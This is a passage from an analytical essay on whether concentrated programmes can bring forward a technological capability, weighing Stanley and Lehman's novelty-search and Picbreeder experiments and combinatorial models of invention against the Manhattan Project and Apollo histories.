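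Comparing Goddard with SpaceX gives a rough idea of how much SpaceX gained from earlier work. SpaceX spent about $90 million developing Falcon 1. Goddard's funding was nearly as large when adjusted for the size of the economy, and about a quarter as large when adjusted for wages. His money came in small amounts over 27 years, which made it harder to use well, and none of his rockets went much above 2.5 kilometres. SpaceX reached orbit six years after its founding. Better management may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the engines, alloys, computers, test data and trained engineers that had accumulated between the 1930s and 2002.

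## The case that inventions wait for open exploration

Private rocket companies inherited many results from people with different aims. Manufacturers improved batteries for other products before Rocket Lab used them to drive its engine pumps, and Soviet engineers designed the R-7 to carry a warhead before it launched Sputnik. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think most important inventions depend on borrowed results like these. They argue that the stepping stones to a distant goal rarely resemble the goal, so people who aim straight at it tend to overlook them. A capability then has to wait until open exploration has produced the results it depends on.

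If this argument is right, money does little to shorten the wait. In the waiting-time formula, a (how much extra effort speeds up a step) would be close to zero for the steps that matter most, so a hundred times the effort would barely help. These steps would get shorter only when somebody working on another problem happened to supply the missing result.

### Why a distant goal can mislead

Stanley and Lehman came to this view through search algorithms, programs that try many possible solutions, keep the best ones and change them at random. Such a program usually scores solutions by how close they come to the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive when that measure leads the search into dead ends. One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips the fingers more tightly when someone pulls. The person has to push their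 fingers further in before they can get them out, and they will reject that first step if they judge each move by how much closer it brings them to freedom.

A finger trap has a single misleading step, and most people solve it within a minute. Lehman and Stanley expect the path to an ambitious goal to have many such steps, which nobody can list in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) extends the claim from algorithms to technology, mathematics and art. These fields have no final goal, and they grow as people with conflicting aims build on recent discoveries. Individuals can still have their own goals. Exploration is still open when one state builds missiles, another builds telescopes and a thousand firms sell things, as long as they don't all want the same result.

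Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) presented the argument to general readers. Its best-known example is the vacuum tube, which controls an electric current and served as a switch in early electronic computers. In a 2025 interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy (*What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?*), Stanley imagined somebody going back to about 1850 and telling the best scientists working on vacuum tubes to build a computer instead. He thought we would then have had neither vacuum tubes nor computers.

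The example is good but not decisive, because vacuum tubes were not the only way to build a computer. In 1941 Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, a programmable computer that used telephone relays instead. Relays also came from people who had no interest in computers, so they support the claim that useful parts tend to come from elsewhere. But they also show that an invention can have more than one set of stepping stones, so a missing result delays it only if nothing else can take that result's place.

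FoAM's reading notes on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which excerpt the book, include the bolder hypothesis that almost nothing a major invention needs was invented with that invention in mind. Rocketry fits this only in part. Goddard and the German rocket society worked on liquid-fuelled engines because they wanted spaceflight, and engines of that kind later launched Sputnik. The batteries that power Rocket Lab's pumps and the missile motor in Conestoga I fit the hypothesis much better.

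Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that never having an objective would be a perversion of his point, and that some resources should support work that has no objective. He said people should choose that work because it interests them, not at random. An experienced researcher's sense of what is interesting draws on everything they have learned, and Stanley points out that the people who make famous lucky discoveries usually have a strong record already.

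### Searching a maze without looking for the exit

Lehman and Stanley tested the argument with simulated robots in two-dimensional mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT copied the networks that scored highest and changed the copies at random, sometimes adding new parts.

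One version of the experiment scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. The other version, which they call novelty search, ignored the goal and scored each robot by how different its finishing point was from those of other robots:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points.

Each robot was compared with the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual in their time. A robot that found a new dead end scored well, even if it was further from the goal than before. Both versions had the same settings otherwise. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder maze a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose robots at random.

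| Maze | Scored by closeness to the goal | Scored by novelty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | Solved in 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

Novelty search and the goal-directed search differed only in how they scored the robots. On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the goal-directed search about 56,000. On the hard maze, novelty search almost always succeeded, while the goal-directed search did no better than choosing at random.

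The bottom row shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. Once robots could leave the maze, they could score well by wandering to a new patch of empty ground, and they learned nothing about getting around obstacles. The choice of score also helped, because it rewarded robots for finishing in new places and the goal was itself a place. A search that kept filling an enclosed maze was likely to get there eventually. Lehman and Stanley chose to score finishing points because the task was to reach a location. They knew what kind of thing they were looking for, even though the score contained no information about where it was.

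Novelty search also has limits in enclosed mazes. According to the passages in FoAM, Stanley and Lehman later generated hundreds of random mazes. Novelty search and goal-directed search both failed more often as the mazes became more complicated, though goal-directed search got worse much faster.

Physics and cost rule out most of what people might try in technology, much as walls block most routes through a maze. The larger difference from a simulated maze is the price of a trial. Novelty search needed about 35,000 simulated robots on average to solve the hard maze, and simulating them cost almost nothing. At $50 million each, 35,000 rocket launches would cost about $1.75 trillion. People can explore on that scale only where trials are cheap or each one pays for itself.

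### Trying to reach the same pictures on purpose

The second experiment used Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network of mathematical functions generated each picture by calculating the brightness at every point. A user picked the ones they liked from 15 pictures and received a new set based on those. They could also publish the result for anyone else to continue from. Almost all the pictures such networks can produce are meaningless, yet users found butterflies, faces, planets and a skull.

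Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that his view of goals began there. He was breeding variations on someone else's picture of an alien's face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and a few steps later he had a car. He would never have started from a face if he had wanted a car. His group looked through the site's records and found that almost every notable picture came from ancestors that looked nothing like it.

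Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to reproduce six of these pictures by setting each one as a target. They used the same algorithm and the same kind of network as Picbreeder, but replaced the human user with a program that kept the pictures most similar to the target. They made 20 attempts at each target, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations per attempt.

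| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original network | Connections in the new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

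Users reached the skull after 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures. Each failed attempt to reproduce it went through about 4.5 million. Even the successful attempts produced clumsy results, with larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the program rewarding small local improvements in similarity, so that it built up each picture piece by piece and never found simple underlying features such as symmetry.

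The program's measure of similarity doesn't seem to have caused the failures. Woolley and Stanley tested it by giving the program the correct network structure for the simplest picture, leaving only the strengths of the connections to find, and the program succeeded in 19 out of 20 attempts. They argue that a more accurate measure would have made the results worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and the program would have rejected them sooner. Human judgement doesn't solve the problem either, because users who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular picture often found it frustrating.

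A more serious weakness is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after users had found them. Aiming at the skull failed 20 times out of 20, but nobody ran Picbreeder another 20 times to see whether undirected users would find the skull again, and they probably wouldn't. Woolley and Stanley largely accept this and suggest judging such a system by whether it keeps producing interesting pictures, whatever they show.

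That is a reasonable way to judge a system for making discoveries, but it is little use to a forecaster, who wants to know when one particular capability will arrive. Stanley himself told O'Shaughnessy that novelty search cannot guarantee a solution to any particular problem. His argument is a reason to expect that aiming at a distant capability will fail, but it doesn't provide an estimate of when open exploration will get there.

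### Rewarding simpler results along the way

Two other simulations fall between searching for a single goal and exploring without one. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski and colleagues, 2003) studied digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves and earned computing time by performing logical operations. The most complex operation evolved only when the organisms were also rewarded for simpler ones. *The evolution of technology within a simple computer model* (Arthur and Polak, 2006) describes a program that started with a basic logic gate and combined parts at random. It kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs and used it as a part in later circuits. The program reached complicated circuits, such as ones that add numbers, through simpler circuits that were useful themselves.

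Both simulations support the idea that complex results depend on simpler ones. In both, however, the researchers decided in advance which results to reward, so neither was a search without goals. A programme with a series of nearer targets might therefore succeed where one with a single distant target gets stuck. Lehman and Stanley discuss this approach, which their field calls incremental evolution, but object that whoever sets the targets must already know the stepping stones, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal.

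Customers can also reward the intermediate steps. A company that can sell something at every stage doesn't need to know where the steps lead. Private rocket companies had little to sell along the way, and had to pay for most of the work of reaching orbit before they earned much.

### How one component can unlock several products

Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible leads to a simple equation for how inventions accumulate. Suppose that an economy has M products and that people make new ones by combining them. There are C(M, i) ways to choose i products out of M, and a small fraction αᵢ of those combinations turns out to be useful. The number of products in the next period is then

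M next = M + α₁ × C(M, 1) + α₂ × C(M, 2) + α₃ × C(M, 3) + …

The fractions get smaller as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to find and test. But the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of products. Ten products make 45 pairs and 120 triples, while 20 products make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, developed a version in which new products appear at random and old ones can disappear. In one of their examples, no product disappears, the economy starts with 10 products, and αᵢ = 0.01ⁱ. An economy with n products then gains new ones at a rate of 1.01ⁿ − 1 per unit of time. The first new product takes almost 10 units of time on average, and reaching 100 products takes about 195. The number of products becomes infinite after another 47 units.

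No real economy will do that, so the end of the curve is unrealistic. The beginning is more useful, because it shows how inventors can work at the same rate for a very long time and produce little, then see inventions arrive quickly. However, the equation gives only the number of products, so it can't be used to predict when a particular one will appear. The curve would also be the same whether the components came from hobbyists or from a state laboratory.

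A small example shows why progress can look so uneven. Suppose that only six products are possible:

| Product | Parts it needs |
|---|---|
| Sailing boat | Hull, sail |
| Land yacht (a cart with a sail) | Wheels, sail |
| Car | Wheels, engine |
| Motorboat | Hull, propeller, engine |
| Aeroplane | Wings, propeller, engine |
| Tractor | Wheels, plough, engine |

An inventor who has only wheels and a hull can make two products by adding a sail, but only one by adding an engine. Suppose the inventor instead spends several years developing wings, a propeller and a plough. None of the six products in this example can be made yet, and an investor might reasonably conclude that the money was wasted. But adding an engine would now make four products possible, while adding a sail would still allow only two.

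Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, studied such reversals, in which one component becomes more useful than another as an innovator's collection grows. Here, a short-sighted innovator picks the sail because it is most useful now. A far-sighted one starts with the engine, but has to know or guess what it will combine with later. Anyone who could see the whole table could plan the best order, so the case for open exploration is strongest where people can see very little of it.

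Ready-made components also change what people can reach. Fink and Teimouri tested this on lists of English words, recipes and drug combinations by treating a group of parts as a single new part. This helped for about 3% of the letter groups they tried, 44% of the drug groups and almost none of the ingredient groups. At least 96% of the groups that helped were already complete words, recipes or treatments. Part of this follows from the way the model counts, since anyone who draws "ad" as a single part has a word straight away.

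The benefit also depended on how many parts a person had. In a small example with ten words, turning "ad" into a single part more than tripled the expected number of words that people could spell if they drew one part at random, but reduced it if they drew three or more. If machines behave the same way, finished components help people with few resources the most, which fits how much small rocket companies gained from buying existing hardware.

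### What American patents record

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to check how often inventors combine existing technologies. The Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes, from a list of about 161,000, for the technologies that make it new. One code covers the use of relatively warm superconductors for measuring and testing.

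Across the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. The share with a single code has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%. About 60% of new patents used a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the other 40% refined an existing combination. That split stayed almost constant for two centuries. But new codes became much rarer after about 1870, and Youn and colleagues conclude that combining existing technologies now drives almost all invention.

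Inventors have plenty left to combine. The list allows about 13 billion pairs of codes, and far more groups of three or four. Most would make useless inventions, so inventors need some way to choose among them. Youn and colleagues give the example of an espresso-making toothbrush.

The codes cover only what is new in an invention, not the other technologies it uses, so they understate how much inventors borrow. When the Patent Office creates a code, it also applies it to older patents that fit. This makes technologies appear to have started earlier, and may make recent inventors look less original than they were.

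The patents are good evidence that inventors depend on existing components. But even a perfect record would settle only part of the argument, because a component counts the same whether it came from a secret weapons programme or a hobbyist. People who believe in concentrated programmes can accept all of this evidence and still argue that a programme is a good way to make components.

### Engineers can calculate ahead

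The simulated robots could sense the direction of the exit but had no map of the maze. A map would have let them avoid the dead ends. Engineers' theories often give them part of such a map, and this is the most important difference between these simulations and real invention.

In rocketry, for example, altitude is a deceptive measure of progress towards orbit in Lehman and Stanley's sense. A programme that rewarded altitude alone would keep firing finned rockets straight up and never build the guidance system that an orbital rocket needs. But engineers don't have to be misled by altitude. They can calculate the speed that orbit requires from the law of gravity, then use the rocket equation to turn that speed into a mass ratio for a given exhaust speed. From these results, they can work out the need for staging, light structures and accurate steering. People who wanted satellites identified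 all three, even though none of them resembles a satellite.

Theory has gaps, though, and engineers fill them by trial and error. Jack Parsons knew what a solid propellant had to do, but he didn't arrive at asphalt by calculation. The rocket equation shows that a rocket needs a light engine with fast exhaust, but not how to keep that engine from exploding. In practice, theory divides one hopeless search into several smaller ones, each with a clear test of success, and a rich organisation can pay for them all at once.

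Of the three kinds of distance, the argument for open exploration is therefore strongest for missing science. In 1850 physicists had not yet discovered the electron, so nobody could have calculated that a vacuum tube would be useful for arithmetic. The atomic bomb was just as hard to aim for until the discovery of fission. Within months of that discovery, physicists had a theory to guide them and could start to estimate how much uranium a bomb would need.

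The argument is weaker for unfinished engineering, where people know roughly which results they lack. It hardly applies to cost, since anyone held back only by money already knows what to build. Open exploration still helps them, because other people's products make the parts cheaper.

### What counts as one step

According to the passages in FoAM, Stanley and Lehman think that setting and pursuing a goal still makes good sense when it is only one stepping stone away. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and American astronauts landed in 1969. The Apollo programme therefore looks like a counterexample to their argument unless the Moon was one stepping stone away in 1961.

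The number of steps that remained before a Moon landing in May 1961 depends on how finely we divide them, just as GPS can be divided into three components or thirteen. One could argue that few remained, since both superpowers had launched satellites, a Soviet cosmonaut had orbited the Earth, and engineers understood large liquid-fuelled rockets. But one could also list a dozen things that nobody had yet done, such as joining two spacecraft in orbit or landing one gently on another world.

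This flexibility makes the argument hard to test. A goal can be called one step away if the programme succeeds and further away if it fails, so no result could count against the theory. Steel and colleagues, for example, write that the Space Shuttle was already in the adjacent possible when Goddard was trying to invent rocketry. The Shuttle first flew in 1981, more than half a century after Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, and needed heat-resistant tiles, flight computers and much else that didn't exist in his day. If the Shuttle was one step away for Goddard, almost any technology that physics permits could be described as one step away.

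The remedy is to judge the distance from what people knew before the outcome. For each programme, a researcher would list the results that were missing when it began, noting which were possible according to existing theory and which people had already demonstrated on a small scale. The list should come from documents of the time, because a historian who knows that a programme worked will tend to see the missing results as minor. The sample must also include failed programmes, or it will contain only goals that turned out to be reachable.

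Such lists make the theory testable. If it is right, programmes that lacked several results, and had no theory of how to get them, should nearly always fail or finish no earlier than everyone else would have. A handful of clear successes among them would be strong evidence against Stanley and Lehman. Capabilities that nobody has reached yet would be the fairest test, because nobody can adjust the list to fit a known outcome.

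## The case that a concentrated programme can bring a capability forward

Supporters of concentrated programmes usually cite two successes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the US Army took charge, and Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after Kennedy set the goal. Whether these successes count against Stanley and Lehman's argument depends on what people already knew when they committed the money and what they still had to discover.

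### What physicists knew before the Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb depends on fission, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, they start a chain reaction. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. By the spring of 1939, anyone who read the physics journals could see that a bomb might be possible.

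It was much less clear whether a bomb would be small enough to use. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, traces how estimates of this mass changed. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, in Paris, published a figure of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, estimated a pound or two for nearly pure uranium-235, an isotope (variety) that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. They assumed fast neutrons, because a bomb that used slow ones would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split.

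That estimate was far too low, as the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, though it would have worked with less. But the Frisch–Peierls memorandum showed that a bomb could be light enough for an aeroplane to carry, and it apparently took the two men only a few days. A British committee called MAUD developed the idea. In July 1941 it estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

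The United States was slow to act. Its government set up a uranium committee in 1939 and spent only about $15 million on the bomb over the next three years. The head of the committee filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded leading American physicists to press for a larger effort. General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942, and the programme spent more than a hundred times as much in the following three years.

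At that point, nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team first achieved in Chicago that December. No plant could separate uranium-235 in useful amounts, and the bomb designs were only theoretical. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Groves's account of a meeting in October 1942, where Groves asked the scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50%, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

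### Several routes at once

The project had two possible materials for a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood, but it is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, so engineers had to separate it using a mass difference of little more than 1%. Plutonium is a different element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, so chemists could extract it much more easily. But in 1942 it existed only in microscopic amounts, and its properties were largely unknown. Groves decided to produce both.

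He also built more than one kind of uranium plant. James Conant, one of the scientists running the programme, had explained why in a letter in the spring of 1942. Five production methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make some six months or a year slower than others. Anyone who dropped a method at that stage might unknowingly be choosing a slower one.

A simple calculation shows the benefit of such bets. Suppose that each method has a 40% chance of working in time, and that unforeseen problems delay a working method by 0 to 12 months, with every delay in that range equally likely.

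| Methods pursued | Chance that at least one works in time | Average delay of the quickest, if all work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6 months |
| 2 | 64% | 4 months |
| 3 | 78% | 3 months |
| 4 | 87% | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 92% | 2 months |

Each extra method costs about as much as the last but helps less. Economists at RAND, who studied weapons development in the 1950s, found that the benefit fell quickly after three or four methods. One of them, Richard Nelson, used the example of the atomic bomb and pointed out that people who are not in a hurry should do more research before building. The calculation also assumes that the methods fail independently. If a bomb had needed ten times as much material as the scientists thought, every method would have been late.

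The project gained more from pursuing several methods than this calculation suggests, because the methods could be combined. By the spring of 1944, neither of the two main processes was enriching uranium well enough. One used electromagnets and the other pumped uranium gas through porous membranes, and Groves had treated them as competitors. That June, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested adding thermal diffusion, a process the Navy was developing that used heat to separate the isotopes. It could not enrich uranium far enough for a bomb, but it could supply the other plants with partly enriched uranium. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

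The new plant raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7% to 0.86%, but every tonne it passed on then contained about a fifth more of the isotope, and the early stages of enrichment take the most work. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), getting from 0.7% to 3% takes a third of all the work. By April 1945 the project was running uranium through the thermal, membrane and electromagnetic plants in turn. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches missed the possibility of combining them, because they assumed that a manager would pick one and drop the rest.

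The project also dropped the method that later proved best. In late 1943, Groves ended work on centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them. Small Soviet and American teams made them work after the war, and Ord reports that they became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. He thinks wartime engineers could have succeeded too, because the necessary changes were fairly minor and used existing techniques. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* claims that another six months would have been enough "without question". That is hard to believe, because American, British and Soviet engineers had all run into trouble with centrifuges, and Popp and colleagues attribute the success of modern ones to many years of work on materials. Still, small teams later succeeded with a cheaper method that the world's richest programme had abandoned, much as Stanley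 and Lehman would expect.

### Building before the research was finished

Groves saved more time by building factories while scientists were still working out what should go in them. If research takes two years and construction takes another two, doing both at the same time can save up to two years, at the risk of ending up with a useless factory. Groves later wrote that the project always assumed success long before it had any real basis for doing so.

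The army began acquiring land for plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, in February 1943. The first reactor started up in September 1944 but soon shut down, because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. The physicists had not foreseen this. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont had added about 500 fuel channels to the 1,500 in the original design as a precaution, and filling these with fuel solved the problem. The membrane plant at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was also a gamble. More than 19,000 people were building it in April 1944, but problems making the membranes delayed the first gas until January 1945.

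The worst surprise came at Los Alamos, where scientists found that their preferred bomb design would not work with plutonium. The design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another to create a critical mass, and they had expected it to work with either uranium or plutonium. In April 1944 they received their first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. The neutrons released would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists had ruled out a plutonium gun. Hanford, which cost about $390 million by the end of 1945, was about to start producing plutonium, and nobody yet knew how to make a bomb with it.

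Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on an alternative, the implosion bomb, since 1943. In this design, explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. The squeeze must be almost perfectly even, so the detonators must fire within about a microsecond of each other. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around this problem in two weeks. His staff ran overlapping experiments on the explosives, the electronics and the neutron source at the centre of the bomb. They lacked both theory and suitable instruments, as Gillier and Lenfle note in *Experimenting in the Unknown*. The laboratory settled on a design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. It exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

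The backup group was a small part of the laboratory's effort, but without it, work on the plutonium bomb would have had to start almost from scratch in the summer of 1944. Ord adds that ignorance may have helped, because the scientists might have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen the problem with the gun at the beginning.

### What the bomb cost

The American programme spent $1.83 billion from the discovery of fission to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. This was a small part of the war effort, equal to about nine days of American military spending. At its peak in 1944, the programme's spending was about 0.4% of the country's GDP. It employed a little over 125,000 people in June 1944, and around 500,000 worked on it at some point. The first bomb killed about 70,000 people in Hiroshima immediately and 140,000 within five months. The second killed about 60% as many in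 Nagasaki.

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, according to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had guessed that the project would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final bill. Congress didn't ask about the difference because the project was secret.

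Ord separates work that needs insight from work that needs "grind", steady progress through money and labour. A government can quickly buy more grind, but it cannot train a leading physicist in three years. The United States had between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists on the Manhattan Project, including many whom the Nazis had driven out of Europe. Other countries could not easily have found as many, whatever they were willing to pay.

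### When the bomb would otherwise have come

Historians are more willing to say that the bomb would have been late than to say how late. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) thinks that if the United States had accepted its own committee's view in early 1941 that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon, it would probably not have had one ready by the summer of 1945. He gives no other date. HistoryNet argues that even with the project, success by 1945 was far from inevitable because it was difficult to make the implosion symmetrical.

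Other countries give some idea of what happened without a large programme. All five major powers at war looked into the atomic bomb, and they started with much the same published physics. Germany had discovered fission and had an official uranium project from 1939. But Popp and colleagues put that project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2. They argue that Germany never tried to build a bomb, and that the greatest obstacle was the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, which explained how a bomb would work and roughly how much material it needed. Without such an explanation, officials had no basis for spending billions.

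Popp and colleagues also conclude that even a determined German programme could not have built a uranium bomb, since the plants at Oak Ridge alone cost about three times as much as the V-2 and similar plants in Germany would have been easy to bomb. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started by about mid-1940, but that success was very unlikely even then. German scientists had rejected graphite for their reactors after measuring how many neutrons it absorbed, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Ord calls the measurement a mistake, but Popp and colleagues think it was correct for German graphite, which was less pure than the American kind.

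The German case supports the argument for concentrated programmes, because similar knowledge led to a bomb only where a government spent heavily. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States also had a larger economy, more scientists and factories that nobody was bombing. It started its programme mainly out of fear of a German bomb, and spent nearly $2 billion racing against a German programme that did not exist. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that American leaders would have rejected such an expensive project if they had thought it would be no use against Germany.

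The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, with a great deal of help. Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. In March 1943 spies reported that ordinary uranium would work and that a reactor would also produce plutonium for a bomb. The physicists then almost immediately found the right arrangement, a lattice of separate uranium lumps. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with saving one to two years. Uranium captured in Germany also brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

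Just knowing that a bomb was possible may have mattered as much. Governments had been reluctant to spend heavily on something that might never work, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These dates don't show how long a country would have taken if no other country had already built a bomb.

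The waiting-time formula gives another rough check. The United States raised its annual spending about 120 times in 1942 and had a bomb three years later. At the old rate of spending, the same work would have taken 3 × 120^a years:

| How well effort bought speed (a) | Years from 1942 at the old rate | Date of the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1947 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1952 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 1975 |

The earliest date is implausible, because at $5 million a year the United States would have needed almost 80 years to pay for Hanford. The latest date doesn't account for better centrifuges, which would have reduced the cost, or for the chance that another country would have started a large programme. A bomb sometime in the 1950s is a reasonable guess, which would mean the Manhattan Project brought it forward by roughly five to fifteen years. Without this concentrated programme, a state would still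 almost certainly have built the bomb, probably through a later and cheaper programme.

### What Apollo started with

On 25 May 1961, when Kennedy proposed a Moon landing, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight, all from Alan Shepard's suborbital flight three weeks earlier. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had flown for 108 minutes in April, so the world's total experience was about two hours.

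The rockets were further along. The American firm Rocketdyne had been developing the F-1 engine since the 1950s, first for the Air Force and then for NASA. A prototype combustion chamber had briefly reached full thrust that April. One F-1 would produce more thrust than the whole rocket that launched Gagarin. Engineers had also test-fired the first stage of a smaller rocket, Saturn I, and had a working engine that burned hydrogen. But Apollo needed many things that nobody had done:

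| Missing in May 1961 | First achieved |
|---|---|
| A person working outside a spacecraft | March 1965 (Soviet Union) |
| Two crewed spacecraft meeting in orbit | December 1965 |
| A crew spending two weeks in space | December 1965 |
| A probe landing gently on the Moon | February 1966 (Soviet Union) |
| Two spacecraft joining in orbit | March 1966 |
| A rocket large enough for a crewed landing | November 1967 |
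| A crew orbiting the Moon | December 1968 |

The United States chose a Moon landing partly because of its stepping-stone distance. In a memo to Vice President Lyndon Johnson in April 1961, Wernher von Braun wrote that the Soviet Union might well win a race to a nearer goal, such as putting a small laboratory in orbit. A Moon landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, so their lead would matter much less. He thought the United States had an excellent chance of getting there first, and his judgement proved correct.

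Money was especially useful in fixing the F-1. The burning propellant could oscillate so violently that it destroyed the engine, as it did in a 1962 test. The engineers had no theory that showed how to prevent this, so they set off small explosive charges in running engines to start the oscillations, then changed the plate that sprayed in the propellant until the oscillations died out on their own. The work took about 2,000 full-scale tests and lasted until 1965. Goddard had faced similar engineering problems with a few assistants and a few thousand dollars at a time.

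### Choosing a route to the Moon

NASA considered three ways to land astronauts on the Moon. It could build an enormous rocket and land the whole spacecraft, or launch the spacecraft in parts and assemble it in orbit around the Earth. The third plan, lunar-orbit rendezvous, was to leave the main spacecraft circling the Moon while two astronauts went down in a small lander. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for this plan, but it seemed reckless at first because the lander would have to rejoin the main spacecraft, and in 1961 nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together even near the Earth.

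The rocket equation shows why the plan was attractive. Landing on the Moon and taking off again each require a change in speed of about 2 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, every tonne that goes down and comes back requires e^(4/3), or about 3.8, tonnes in lunar orbit. The main spacecraft, with its fuel for the journey home, weighed about 17 tonnes there. Landing it and returning it to orbit would have required about 65 tonnes, but the Saturn V rocket could send less than 50 tonnes towards the Moon. NASA instead used a separate lander that weighed about 15 tonnes.

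NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous in July 1962. Von Braun had preferred assembly in Earth orbit, which would have given his own centre more work, but he changed his mind a month before the decision. Unlike the Manhattan Project, NASA compared the main routes on paper, because the physics was reliable enough to choose between them, and paid for competing hardware only where calculation could not identify the better option. Two firms developed rival designs for the lander's descent engine for over a year before NASA picked one.

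### Testing the whole rocket at once

Rocket engineers normally tested one stage at a time. The first four flights of Saturn I, between 1961 and 1963, carried dummy upper stages filled with water or left empty. In late 1963 George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, ordered that the first Saturn V fly with all three stages working and a spacecraft on top. Von Braun's engineers thought this was dangerous, because if a lower stage failed, the flight would destroy the expensive stages above it before anyone learned anything from them.

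If each stage had a 90% chance of working, all three would work on 73% of flights. That is a good gamble when the alternative is using up several rockets and a year or more on partial tests. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook badly, lost two engines and could not restart its third stage. NASA still put a crew on the next one and sent it around the Moon that December. The sixth Saturn V carried Apollo 11. Von Braun later accepted that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision.

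Haste also did harm. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed three astronauts in a spacecraft that contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. NASA did not fly a crew again until October 1968.

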